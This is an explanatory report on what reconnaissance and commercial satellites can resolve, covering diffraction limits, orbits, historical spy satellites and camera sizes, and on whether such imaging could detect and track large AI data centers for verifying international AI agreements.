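# What reconnaissance satellites can see, and whether they could monitor AI development

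## How satellites take pictures and what an AI data center looks like

Reconnaissance satellites are spacecraft that take images of the ground for governments. Since 1960, states have used them to count missiles, track the construction of ships and reactors, and check whether other states comply with arms control treaties. Companies now also sell satellite images to almost anyone. With the growth of artificial intelligence (AI), some researchers and officials want to know whether a state could use satellite images to tell if another state is building or running a large AI project.

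Developers of the largest AI models use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. Satellites cannot see the software, but they can photograph this infrastructure from the outside. How much the images reveal depends partly on the camera and its orbit, and partly on what a data center looks like from above.

### Optical, radar and thermal images

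Most satellite images are optical. The camera collects visible and near-infrared sunlight reflected from the ground, and the result looks much like a photograph taken from an aircraft. Optical imaging needs daylight and a clear sky. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that cloud and smoke can hide a site completely. Cloud is a serious obstacle in rainy regions.

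Radar imaging (in full, synthetic aperture radar) needs no sunlight because the satellite sends out its own microwave pulses and records the echoes. Microwaves are centimeters to a meter long, so they pass through cloud, but such long waves produce blurred images unless the antenna is very large. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* gives the example of a satellite using 5 cm waves, which would need an antenna about 4,250 m long to reach a resolution of 10 m. That is too long to fly, so the satellite instead gathers echoes from many points along its path, and a computer combines them as if one enormous antenna had received them all. Using this method, a US company released a commercial radar image with 16 cm detail in 2023, according to the OECD. Radar images are harder to read than photographs because walls and metal structures return strong echoes and a grain called speckle covers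 the whole picture.

Thermal imaging records the infrared light that warm objects give off. It works at night but not through cloud. It could help monitor data centers because nearly all the electricity that enters one leaves as heat. But the images are coarse. SatVu's thermal satellite HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 m at best, which the Federation of American Scientists calls unusually fine for this type of sensor. In its report, the Federation expects images at that resolution to show the warmth of roofs, cooling units and substations, but it leaves testing this to future research.

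### Orbits, pixels and return visits

The detail in a satellite image depends largely on the satellite's distance from the ground. A low Earth orbit lies below 2,000 km, and ESA's *Types of orbits* (2020) puts the practical minimum at about 180 km because of the atmosphere. A satellite in low orbit moves at roughly 7.8 km per second and circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. In a geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, a satellite matches the Earth's rotation and so stays above one spot. Three such satellites can cover nearly the whole globe, which is why weather services use them.

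The height of geostationary orbit makes buildings much harder to spot. It is 58 times as high as the 617 km orbit of WorldView-3, a commercial imaging satellite, so the same telescope there would show detail 58 times coarser. Operators therefore fly their sharpest cameras low, even though a low satellite is over any given site for only a few minutes at a time.

Many of these satellites follow a polar orbit, travelling roughly from pole to pole while the Earth turns underneath, so one satellite eventually passes over every region. A Sun-synchronous orbit is a polar orbit, usually at 600 to 800 km, that brings the satellite over each place at the same local time of day. Shadows then fall in much the same way in each image, so changes between two dates are easier for an analyst to spot.

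Ground sample distance is the width of ground covered by one pixel of an image. Resolution is the smallest separation at which an observer can tell two objects apart. People often say "resolution" when they mean ground sample distance. The Federation of American Scientists does this, and NASA warns of the same confusion in radar work. The two can differ considerably. Two cooling fans in neighboring pixels merge into one blob, and an observer can tell them apart only if there is a contrasting pixel between them. Smaller pixels also don't help when the telescope blurs the light across several of them. Every telescope has a limit on the detail it can resolve, set by the width of its mirror and its distance from the ground.

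The European satellite Sentinel-2 supplies free images with 10 m pixels, enough to show that someone has cleared a field and put up a large building. The Federation of American Scientists calls for pixels of 50 cm or smaller to identify a data center's main equipment. The small fans on some cooling units become distinct only when pixels are smaller than 30 cm.

Satellites that capture finer detail usually have a narrower swath, which is the width of the strip of ground they image in one pass. According to NASA's *Landsat sensors* (2017), the US mapping satellite Landsat 8 has a swath of 185 km and takes 16 days to cover the Earth, because neighboring strips on the same day lie 2,752 km apart. WorldView-3, which has far smaller pixels, has a swath of 13.1 km.

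Revisit time is how long a satellite, or a group of them, takes to be able to image the same place again. It depends on how slanted a view the user will accept, because a satellite can turn to photograph places well off to the side of its track. The International Charter Space and Major Disasters, which shares satellite images for disaster relief, lists WorldView-3's revisit time as under one day for images with 1 m pixels, or 4.5 days if the view must stay within 20 degrees of vertical. Either is often enough to follow construction, which takes more than a few months at even the fastest large sites. *AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI computing, describes the largest as going from empty land to operation in under two years. A satellite that returns every few days will probably miss a truck delivery of chips, which may be over in an hour.

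An ordinary camera exposes a whole frame at once. Most imaging satellites scan a strip instead, because the ground slides past so quickly. The point beneath WorldView-3 moves at almost 7 km per second, so in a thousandth of a second the view shifts by 7 m, or more than twenty pixels of 30 cm. A long line of detectors is set across the direction of flight, and the satellite's motion sweeps it over the ground, much as the bar of light in a photocopier sweeps over a page. Each time the line moves forward by one pixel, it records a new row. With 30 cm pixels, each row gets about 44 millionths of a second, which is too short to collect enough light for a good picture. Designers therefore often place many lines side by side, so that each records the same row of ground in turn, and add up the results. NASA gives two more reasons for using a strip scanner on Landsat 8: it has no moving parts to break,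 as they did on Landsat 7, and its detectors have longer to collect light than those in the older design, which swept from side to side. A strip scanner also needs fewer detectors. Capturing a square frame as wide as WorldView-3's swath at once, with 30 cm pixels, would take a sensor of about 1.9 billion pixels.

### The data center as a physical object

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are close together, share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. As a rule of thumb, "close together" means within about 10 km, so a single data center may be a campus of many buildings.

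The chips are kept in data halls, which are long, low buildings with flat and often pale roofs. Each hall contains rows of server cabinets called racks. Each server combines several AI chips with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Optical satellites can't see any of this equipment once the roof is on.

High-voltage lines bring electricity to an outdoor substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and cables, sometimes underground, carry it to the halls. Some sites also have their own gas turbines. Rows of diesel generators usually stand beside the halls in case the main supply fails. Most large sites remove heat through chillers, which are box-shaped refrigeration units, or through cooling towers with large fans on top. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation to distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse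 or a factory. This is a good rule, but it has known exceptions. For example, Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

AI data centers can be very large. At Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, the main building covers 0.07 square kilometers and the whole site covers 0.39, according to Epoch AI. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, covers 3.5 square kilometers, about a tenth of which is taken up by the main buildings. Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana would cover 11 square kilometers. The main Colossus building would fill about 700 pixels even in Sentinel-2's coarse images, and nearly 800,000 in an image with 30 cm pixels. Buildings this large are easy to detect in satellite images, but detecting them doesn't reveal what is inside.

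### From chips to megawatts

AI chips vary widely in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by the US company Nvidia. Epoch AI works it out from the peak rate at which the chips perform 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI training:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

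H100-equivalents measure computing capacity relative to the H100's peak rate, so they must be converted to estimate electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the usual rule of thumb throughout, that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW) before cooling, or one kilowatt each. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to become unreliable below roughly 10 MW.

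One kilowatt per chip is a rounded figure, and it is somewhat low for H100s. The chip alone draws 700 watts, according to the semiconductor analysts at SemiAnalysis, and the rest of the server adds considerably to that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses Nvidia's datasheet for a complete server to estimate about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 13 MW for 10,000. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Nvidia's GB200 draws 1,200 watts per chip, but its speed has increased by more than its power use.

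Epoch AI publishes both power and computing capacity for four of the largest sites, and the ratio of the two gives a rough check on the rule. The power column shows IT power, the power capacity needed for the computing hardware alone.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
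| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |

The rule falls in the middle of the range. This is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI often has no count of the chips at a site and estimates it from the power and the likely chip type. In those cases, the last column partly reflects Epoch AI's own assumptions. The rule will also become outdated as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a figure of about 1.6 times more performance per watt each year. If that continues, the same 10 MW will support about four times as much computing in three years, and an agreement that set its limit in H100-equivalents would apply to smaller and smaller buildings.

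Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to IT power, so a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 12 to 15 MW.

New Carlisle, the largest site that Epoch AI tracked as of November 2026, has about a hundred times the IT power of a 10 MW site. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives estimates that fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which for New Carlisle means a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. These figures are for capacity, and such sites consume about 60 to 80% of it on average. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

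### What outsiders know about military satellites

The operators of civilian satellites publish their orbits, swath widths and pixel sizes. A state that wanted to watch a rival's data centers would also use its own military satellites, which are part of what arms control treaties call national technical means. Governments mostly keep secret how wide these satellites' mirrors are, how detailed their images are, how many images they take in a day and what they photograph. The United States also does not publish the orbits of its reconnaissance satellites.

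A reconnaissance satellite's orbit is its hardest feature to hide, because the satellite still reflects sunlight after dusk. Amateur observers time its passage against the stars, and with enough sightings they can calculate its height and path. Images occasionally become public too. In August 2019 President Donald Trump posted a US photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site on Twitter, and amateurs used the viewing angle and the shadows to work out which satellite had taken it. Governments also sometimes release old material. In 1995 the United States declassified the pictures that its first photographic reconnaissance satellites had taken on film between 1960 and 1972. Outsiders can also use physics to estimate the finest detail a camera could record, which is limited by the height of its orbit and the width of its mirror.

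Figures for military satellites are therefore official, estimated or calculated. Official figures, which governments have published, are the most reliable, but there are few of them and most describe satellites that stopped working decades ago. Estimated figures are outsiders' inferences from clues such as a tracked orbit or a leaked image, and they can be too high or too low. A leaked image, for instance, shows what one satellite managed on one day at one angle, which may not be its best. Calculated figures come from the laws of optics and give the limit that no conventional camera with a given mirror width can beat from a given height. For a satellite still in service, however, the mirror width is usually itself an estimate.

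## Working out the smallest detail a satellite can see

Even a perfect telescope can't focus light to a point. Light waves spread slightly as they pass through its opening, an effect called diffraction, so a tiny bright spot on the ground becomes a small disc in the image, with faint rings around it. When two spots are close together, their discs merge and the camera records one blob. More pixels don't separate them. The discs shrink only if the mirror is wider, the ground is nearer or the light has a shorter wavelength. The diffraction limit combines these three quantities:

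smallest detail = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width

The factor 1.22 comes from the mirror's round shape and the convention that two spots count as separate once the center of one falls on the first dark ring around the other.

The limit applies to telling things apart. A camera can still register a smaller object if it contrasts strongly with its surroundings. The satellite catalog eoPortal reports, for example, that scientists at the British Antarctic Survey counted albatrosses in WorldView-3 images in which each bird was only a few white pixels. On one island, their count came within about 7% of the number they expected from ground observations. But they knew beforehand that the white dots on that island were likely to be albatrosses.

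### Worked examples

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US spy satellite agency, has launched a series of large satellites called KH-11s since 1976. Outsiders usually estimate that their mirrors are 2.4 m wide, the same as the Hubble Space Telescope's, but the evidence is indirect. NASA chose 2.4 m for Hubble partly because manufacturers already had the technology from military satellites. The NRO later gave NASA two unused telescopes with 2.4 m mirrors, but observers now think these came from a different, cancelled program. Some estimates for the later KH-11s are closer to 3 m.

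Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometers, or 0.00000055 m. For a 2.4 m mirror at a distance of 250 km, the calculation is:

1.22 × 0.00000055 m × 250,000 m ÷ 2.4 m = 0.07 m

The calculated limit is therefore 7 cm from 250 km, and 14 cm from 500 km. A 3 m mirror would lower the first figure to about 6 cm, so the uncertainty about the mirror matters less than the height. KH-11s have elongated orbits. Amateur observers tracked one whose height ranged from about 270 km to nearly 1,000 km, so its limit varied between about 8 and 28 cm.

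Thermal images are so coarse because warm objects give off infrared light with a long wavelength, around 10 micrometers, or about 18 times that of green light. By the same formula, the 2.4 m mirror at 250 km could distinguish two warm objects only if they were at least about 1.3 m apart.

WorldView-3 has a 1.1 m mirror, according to the image reseller Apollo Mapping. Its retired sister satellite had the same mirror width and the same 617 km orbit, as Maxar's *WorldView-4* (2020) confirms. The formula gives both a limit of 38 cm, yet the operator advertised a resolution of 31 cm. That figure is the ground sample distance, which depends on different parts of the camera:

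ground sample distance = width of one detector element × distance ÷ focal length

The focal length is the distance over which the telescope brings light to a focus. WorldView-3's is 16 m, so 31 cm pixels imply detector elements about 8 thousandths of a millimeter wide. Halving the width of the elements would halve the pixel size but would not change the 38 cm limit.

### A test: the 2019 image of an Iranian launch site

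The picture that President Trump published in August 2019 offers a rare chance to compare these calculations with an image from a satellite still in service. It shows a launch pad in Iran just after a rocket exploded. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies satellite images at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, at first thought a drone must have taken it, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows* (2022). Boise State Public Radio's *Amateurs Identify U.S. Spy Satellite Behind President Trump's Tweet* (2019) notes that even writing painted on the edge of the pad was crisp.

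Marco Langbroek, a satellite tracker in the Netherlands, worked out where the camera had been. A round launch pad looks like an ellipse when seen at an angle, and the ratio of the ellipse's short axis to its long axis is the sine of the satellite's angle above the horizon. Langbroek's *Image from Trump tweet identified as imagery by USA 224* (2019) puts the angle at 46 degrees. Michael Thompson, another amateur, had already noticed that USA 224, a satellite launched in 2011 that most observers take for a KH-11, passed over the site that day. Langbroek calculated from amateur tracking data two and a half days old that USA 224 was 46 degrees above the horizon at 09:44:21 Universal Time, when it was 283 km high and 385 km from the pad.

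Langbroek made a second estimate of the time from the shadow of a mast beside the pad. The Sun's direction matched a time of 09:46:25, two minutes later than the first estimate and within the margin of error. He also simulated the view from the satellite's calculated position, and it looked very much like the photograph. Cees Bassa, another tracker, independently calculated a similar viewing angle.

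One reader objected that the published image was a photograph of a paper print, so a tilted phone could also have made the circle look squashed. Langbroek replied that people normally hold a phone square to the paper, and that a strong tilt would have made one side of the picture blurrier than the other. There is little doubt about which satellite took the image, because the time and the simulated view both match.

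The resolution is less certain. Langbroek did not measure it from the picture but calculated it, assuming a 2.4 m mirror, and got a limit of just under 10 cm at the lowest point of the orbit. At the actual distance of 385 km, the formula gives 11 cm across the line of sight. Along the line of sight, the slanted view stretches this to about 15 cm on flat ground. *The Open Sky*, in The New Atlantis, reports that other outsiders have estimated from the image that US satellites can capture objects of four inches (10 cm) or perhaps smaller. These figures agree well, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the mirror width is assumed. The original image may also be sharper than the phone's copy of it.

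The US government formally declassified the image in 2022, after a request from the broadcaster NPR, but withheld many of the accompanying details. Robert Cardillo, a former head of the agency that produced it, told NPR he was certain other countries had studied the picture to learn what US satellites can do. Michigan Public reports that commercial images are now nearly as good as the government's.

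### Seeing fine detail from geostationary orbit

A camera in geostationary orbit could watch one region all day, but its mirror would have to be enormous. These are the mirror widths that the formula requires for green light, looking straight down:

| Height | Mirror for 1 m detail | Mirror for 30 cm detail | Mirror for 10 cm detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 km | 0.17 m | 0.56 m | 1.7 m |
| 500 km | 0.34 m | 1.1 m | 3.4 m |
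| 617 km (WorldView-3) | 0.41 m | 1.4 m | 4.1 m |
| 35,786 km (geostationary) | 24 m | 80 m | 240 m |

A KH-11 moved to geostationary orbit would resolve about 10 m, enough to notice a large building but not the equipment around it.

In 2010 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, began a program called MOIRE to find out whether very large, lightweight telescopes were possible. Its engineers replaced the glass mirror with a plastic membrane about as thick as kitchen wrap. They etched circular grooves into the membrane to bend light toward a sensor. The grooves were hundreds of micrometers wide at the center and 4 micrometers wide at the edge. The satellite would have launched with its membranes folded into a bundle about 6 m across, then opened them into a lens 20 m wide.

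According to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s MOIRE*, each satellite had to image an area of 10 by 10 km at least once a second, show moving vehicles, resolve better than 2.5 m and cost less than $500 million. DARPA itself spoke of 1 m detail, which is close to the physical limit, since the formula gives 1.2 m for a 20 m lens.

The engineers got as far as a ground prototype, which took the first images ever made with membrane optics. DARPA's *First Folding Space Telescope Aims to “Break the Glass Ceiling”* (2013) reports that they raised the share of light the membrane used from 30% to 55%, compared with nearly 90% for glass. They expected a complete system to weigh about a seventh as much as a conventional one. DARPA's *MOIRE* says the program's second phase called for making only a section of a 5 m lens, and now lists it as complete.

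DARPA also planned a small test in orbit with the US Air Force Academy, on a satellite called FalconSAT-7. According to eoPortal, this was a student project to photograph the Sun through a membrane, so it would not have tested images of the ground. Kulu, in *FalconSAT-7 Spacecraft*, records that it launched in June 2019 and fell back into the atmosphere in July 2021. By the end of 2019, he had found no reports that it worked. MOIRE showed that a membrane can form an image, but nobody in the program attempted the much harder problem of unfolding a 20 m lens in space and holding it precisely in shape.

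### From 12 m to 10 cm

In August 1960, the first successful mission of CORONA, the first US photographic reconnaissance satellite, returned film that showed detail down to 40 feet (12 m). From September 1967, the best CORONA cameras could show detail down to 6 feet (1.8 m), according to *Declassified Satellite Imagery*, the US Geological Survey's guide to the film. A CORONA photograph of Moscow from 1970 shows the line of people waiting to see Lenin's tomb.

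CORONA photographed large areas. For a closer look at particular sites, the United States built a second series, GAMBIT, which flew lower. GAMBIT-1 reached a resolution of 2.5 feet (76 cm) on its second mission in 1963, according to a history by the NRO. Its successor, GAMBIT-3, started at around two feet (61 cm) in 1966 and improved fairly quickly to about 30 cm, according to The Space Review, an online magazine with many articles on declassified satellites.

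| Year | Satellite | Best detail | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | CORONA, first camera | 12 m | Official |
| 1963 | GAMBIT-1 | 76 cm | Official |
| 1967 | CORONA, last camera | 1.8 m | Official |
| Late 1960s | GAMBIT-3 | About 30 cm | Estimated |
| 1976 | GAMBIT-3 | 11 cm | Quoted on a forum |
| 2014 | WorldView-3 | 31 cm pixels | Published by the operator |
| 2019 | USA 224 (KH-11) | About 10 cm | Estimated |
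| 2023 | Commercial radar | 16 cm | Published by the operator |

The figures are not exactly comparable. Those for film satellites are resolutions, while WorldView-3's is a pixel size, which makes the satellite look better than it is.

The 1976 figure comes from a contributor to the online thread *KH-7 GAMBIT-1 / KH-8 GAMBIT-3 / KH-9 HEXAGON*, who quotes a description of it as the best so far. A forum post is weak evidence, and the official description is only that objects less than 2 feet across were visible. But the figure is physically plausible. GAMBIT-3 had an aperture of 43.5 inches (1.1 m) and flew at 65 to 90 nautical miles (120 to 167 km), according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *GAMBIT 3 KH-8 Reconnaissance Satellite*. At those altitudes, the calculated limit is 7 to 10 cm. WorldView-3 has a mirror of the same width but flies four to five times higher, so its limit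 is four to five times coarser.

If the forum figure is right, the finest known detail has hardly changed in fifty years. Designers of the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a planned US Air Force space station with a large camera, had aimed for finer detail, about 15 cm and possibly 10 cm. In 1974, according to The Space Review, a scientific panel of the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed the value of going beyond what GAMBIT provided, probably to 15 or 10 cm. Coarser images were enough to count missile silos, but one argument for sharper ones was that they could show the characteristics of Soviet and Chinese weapons and so help the United States design its own.

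The larger changes since then have been in speed and access. CORONA's film came down in capsules that aircraft caught in the air, while a KH-11 transmits its pictures within minutes. Private companies now sell images that only governments once had. In 2016 the US company DigitalGlobe had five satellites with pixels between 31 and 50 cm, according to its *DG Constellation Brochure* (2016). Legal limits caused part of the delay. The US government did not let its companies sell images sharper than 50 cm until 2014, when it lowered the limit to 25 cm. The New Atlantis gives 16 cm as the limit from August 2023, which matches the record commercial radar image of that year.

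Radar can reach such detail from high orbits because a satellite can make up for the greater distance by collecting echoes along a longer stretch of its orbit. Unlike an optical telescope's resolution, radar's isn't limited by the size of a mirror.

### The 10 cm commercial satellite

On March 14, 2025, the US company Albedo launched Clarity-1, a satellite meant to take visible-light images with 10 cm pixels, but it never delivered an image that sharp. The OECD cites the launch as a sign of how fast commercial images are improving.

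Albedo's *Clarity-1* (2026) explains what went wrong. The satellite steered with four gyroscopes, and in April one stopped after its bearing overheated. The engineers switched off the other three and controlled the satellite with magnetic rods that push against the Earth's magnetic field. This kept it stable enough to descend to its working orbit, but the first images were smeared across more than 50 pixels. New software that could steer with three gyroscopes made the images much sharper, and cars were visible after a few focus adjustments. Three days after the good images began, a second gyroscope showed the same signs of wear, and the engineers never regained reliable control. Focusing a large telescope in orbit takes dozens of rounds of adjustment, and they could not finish them. They lost contact nine months into the mission.

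Albedo says it proved 98% of the technology needed for 10 cm images. That may be fair as a count of working parts, but cars are also visible in commercial images with 30 cm pixels. The company now blames the gyroscopes' lubricant, which could not withstand the temperatures the specifications allowed, and says that running the gyroscopes cooler will solve the problem. Before it lost contact with the satellite, Albedo had already decided to stop selling images and build low-flying satellites for other operators, as Payload's *Albedo Drops its Commercial Imagery Business* reports.

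Even a fully working Clarity-1 would not have separated objects 10 cm apart. In an online discussion, a reader calculated that a 1 m mirror at 250 km has a diffraction limit of about 17 cm. Topher Haddad, Albedo's chief executive, replied that 10 cm was the ground sample distance. He added that the diffraction limit is an incomplete measure because vibration and smear also affect image sharpness.

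### Why detail is no longer improving quickly

To get three times finer detail, an operator has to fly the satellite three times lower or use a mirror three times as wide. WorldView-3 would need a 4.1 m mirror to resolve 10 cm from its present orbit. Large glass mirrors are heavy and hard to make, and in 2013 DARPA warned that they would soon be too large and costly to launch on even the biggest rockets of the time.

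A satellite that flies lower can see the same detail with a smaller mirror, but the thin air at those heights slows it down until it falls, and GAMBIT-3 missions lasted only 31 days on average. Single oxygen atoms, which are common at these heights, also eat away at solar panels. Horzempa's *Advanced Gambit and VHR* describes a proposed successor that would have dipped to 120 or 130 km, presumably only briefly, to take the sharpest pictures.

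Clarity-1 did succeed at this. Its thrusters held it in a low orbit for months, its solar panels kept their full power, and drag was 12% lower than the design target. Albedo concludes from measurements between 350 and 380 km that such a satellite could last an average of five years at 275 km. If this extrapolation holds, a commercial operator could get images more than twice as sharp as WorldView-3's from a mirror of the same width. Covering the globe from very low orbits would take 20 to 30% more satellites, according to Haddad.

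The atmosphere sets a third limit. Moving air bends light slightly, which is why stars twinkle. The effect is much milder for a satellite than for an astronomer on the ground, because most of the turbulent air is near the ground, far from the satellite's camera. Similarly, text under tracing paper is readable when the paper lies flat on the page but blurs when someone lifts it. If air 10 km above the ground bends light by one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree), a point on the ground appears to shift by about 5 cm. The same bend just in front of a camera at 250 km would shift it by 1.2 m.

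Physicists calculated in the 1960s that typical atmospheric turbulence prevents a camera looking straight down from seeing details smaller than about 5 cm, whatever its height. A 3.4 m mirror at 250 km would reach that limit. If the usual estimate of the KH-11's mirror is correct, its own limit is 7 cm, so a larger telescope could improve on it only by reaching about 5 cm. Stories of satellites that read newspapers or recognize faces are therefore very hard to believe.

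### What 10 cm adds for a data center

An object fills nine times as many pixels in a 10 cm image as in a 30 cm image, which can let an analyst recognize a small object instead of only noticing it. A truck 2.5 m wide is about 8 pixels across at 30 cm and 25 at 10 cm, so at 10 cm an analyst has a much better chance of identifying the model or reading large markings on its roof. At a data center, 10 cm images would mainly help analysts examine outdoor equipment, such as the smaller cooling fans, and any deliveries under way when a satellite passed.

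Sharper images help little with the buildings themselves, because the buildings are already easy to see and a sharper picture of a roof doesn't show which chips are underneath. Weapons analysts have long worked with this limitation. Lewis says in Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors* that he and his colleagues never see a nuclear weapon or a missile, and are lucky to see a vehicle carrying one. They study the infrastructure instead. If a factory gets bigger, it is perhaps making more of something. A data center's halls, substation and cooling plant are large enough to study the same way, and commercial satellites have been able to photograph objects of that size for years.

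## Working out how much ground a gigapixel or terapixel camera covers

An operator who knows where a data center is needs to photograph only a few square kilometers. Finding one at an unknown location can mean photographing a whole country, so the amount of ground in each image matters as well as the detail. The number of pixels depends on the area and the ground sample distance:

pixels = area ÷ (ground sample distance)²

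With 10 cm pixels, one square meter takes 100 pixels and one square kilometer takes 100 million. A gigapixel image (a billion pixels) therefore covers 10 km². A terapixel image (a trillion) covers 10,000 km², and a petapixel image (a thousand trillion) covers 10 million km², about the area of the United States. A 30 cm pixel covers nine times the area of a 10 cm pixel, so 10 cm images need nine times as many pixels as 30 cm images of the same place.

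| Place | Area (km²) | 10 cm pixels | 30 cm pixels | 1 m pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate campus, Abilene | 3.5 | 350 megapixels | 39 megapixels | 3.5 megapixels |
| New York City, land only | 778 | 78 gigapixels | 8.6 gigapixels | 0.8 gigapixels |
| China | 9.6 million | 960 terapixels | 107 terapixels | 9.6 terapixels |
| All land on Earth | 149 million | 15 petapixels | 1.7 petapixels | 149 terapixels |

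At 30 cm, the whole Stargate campus fits into fewer pixels than many phone cameras have. China needs nearly three million times as many.

The rule doesn't depend on the camera's distance from the ground. A camera farther away needs a longer focal length to keep its pixels the same size on the ground and a wider mirror to keep the image sharp, but it doesn't need more pixels to cover the same area.

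### The petapixel debate

In March 2026, members of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed, argued about this distinction. The debate began with a post called *Petapixel cameras won't exist soon* (2026), whose writer wanted private citizens to be able to help enforce a pause in AI development. The writer argued that governments can already watch chip factories and large computing clusters, but citizens have to rely on what governments tell them. A government itself racing to build superintelligent AI could ban private drones, shut down satellite companies and control the supply of powerful cameras. Citizens would then need a camera outside the country's borders, which the writer took to mean seeing 10 cm detail from 10,000 km away. The writer thought this would require a petapixel camera and did not expect one to exist within ten years.

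Another member replied that the number of pixels needed does not depend on distance. One square kilometer at 10 cm per pixel takes 100 megapixels, whether someone walks around it with an ordinary camera, flies a drone over it or photographs it from space. By the same arithmetic, New York City takes 77.8 gigapixels.

The writer answered that the post assumed a single camera with a field of view of about 120 degrees, which explains the petapixels. From 10,000 km up, a view that wide contains about 30 petapixels if each pixel covers 10 cm directly below. But the Earth would fill only about a sixth of the view, and the rest of the pixels would record empty space. A narrower view of one city would take only gigapixels at the same detail. The writer accepted this as technically true and said that the hard part was resolving 10 cm from such a distance. That is right, since by the diffraction formula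 it would take a mirror 67 m wide.

The debate also covered face recognition, which the writer believed 10 cm images would allow. At 10 cm a face is only about two pixels wide, and the member who had done the pixel arithmetic said recognition would need a resolution of about 3 mm. Someone else raised the diffraction limit. Resolving 3 mm from 2,500 km would require a mirror about 500 m wide, or some 7,500 telescopes the size of the James Webb Space Telescope. Combining light from separate telescopes could reduce that number, but operators would have to hold them in position to within a wavelength of light. The writer replied that no law of physics forbids building such things. But the atmosphere would blur anything smaller than about 5 cm, so even a perfect telescope in orbit could not produce images sharp enough to recognize a face.

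The writer also miscalculated in stating that one petapixel camera could cover the United States at 3 mm per pixel. The country's area is about 9.8 trillion square meters, and a 3 mm pixel covers 0.000009 square meters, so the image would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ pixels, or roughly a thousand petapixels. A one-petapixel image could cover the country only at a coarser resolution of 10 cm per pixel.

Companies in several countries sell satellite images sharp enough to show the cooling equipment at AI data centers, so checking on these sites doesn't require a petapixel camera or enough detail to recognize faces. A satellite in low orbit is outside every country's borders but only a few hundred kilometers up. Citizens who buy the images still depend on a company and on the government that licenses it, but they can choose a company outside the country they want to watch.

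### The largest cameras in use

The largest cameras that watch the ground fly on aircraft. DARPA and the defense company BAE Systems developed one called ARGUS-IS, which combines images from 368 five-megapixel sensors into one image of about 1.8 gigapixels. sUAS News' *Autonomous Real-time Ground Ubiquitous Surveillance* (2010) gives its speed as 15 frames per second, or 27 gigapixels per second. BAE declared the first test flight, on a Black Hawk helicopter, a success in February 2010.

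By July 2014, the US Air Force was flying the sensor on Reaper drones as part of the Gorgon Stare system. FlightGlobal reported that a single drone could watch everything that moved in an area of up to 100 km² for several hours, compared with 16 km² for the system's first version. The wider view reduces the detail. *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*, a paper by the sensor's developers, bases its calculations on 15 cm pixels, at which 1.8 gigapixels cover only about 41 km². Spreading the same number of pixels over 100 km² makes each one about 23 cm wide.

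Sierra Nevada Corporation, which makes Gorgon Stare, now advertises 8.1 gigapixels of visible-light imagery in *Gorgon Stare Benefits & Features*, but does not specify whether that is the size of a single frame. Either way, a drone with such a camera has to fly over or near the area it watches, and few states would let a rival's drone that close to their data centers.

The largest digital camera of any kind belongs to the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began a ten-year survey of the southern sky on June 30, 2026. *The On-Sky Performance of the LSST Camera CCD Array* (MacBride, Roodman and colleagues, 2026) describes its 3.2-gigapixel sensor, which is made of 189 chips and has pixels 10 micrometers wide. The electronics can read out the whole sensor in 2 seconds, but engineers slowed this to 3 seconds to reduce noise. According to Rubin Observatory, the sensor is 64 cm across and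 the camera weighs about 2,800 kg.

Cameras in orbit have been smaller. The European star-mapping satellite Gaia carried almost a billion pixels on 106 chips with a total area of 0.38 m², which ESA has called the largest sensor array ever flown in space. China plans to launch a larger one, perhaps in early 2027, on Xuntian, which is also an astronomy telescope. Xuntian will have 2.5 billion pixels and a 2 m mirror, according to the Space.com article *China previews how powerful its new Xuntian space telescope will be*.

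Cameras that photograph the Earth one frame at a time are much smaller still. In October 2022 the Danish camera maker Phase One announced that one of its 150-megapixel cameras was working in low orbit for a US customer (Sensors and Systems, *Phase One Announces Successful Operation of 150MP Camera*, 2022).

| Camera | Location | Pixels per frame | Ground covered with 30 cm pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
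| Phase One | Low orbit | 0.15 billion | 14 km² |
| Gaia | Space, looking at stars | Almost 1 billion | About 90 km² |
| ARGUS-IS | Aircraft | 1.8 billion | 170 km² |
| Xuntian | Planned for orbit, looking at stars | 2.5 billion | 225 km² |
| Rubin Observatory | Mountain in Chile, looking at stars | 3.2 billion | 290 km² |
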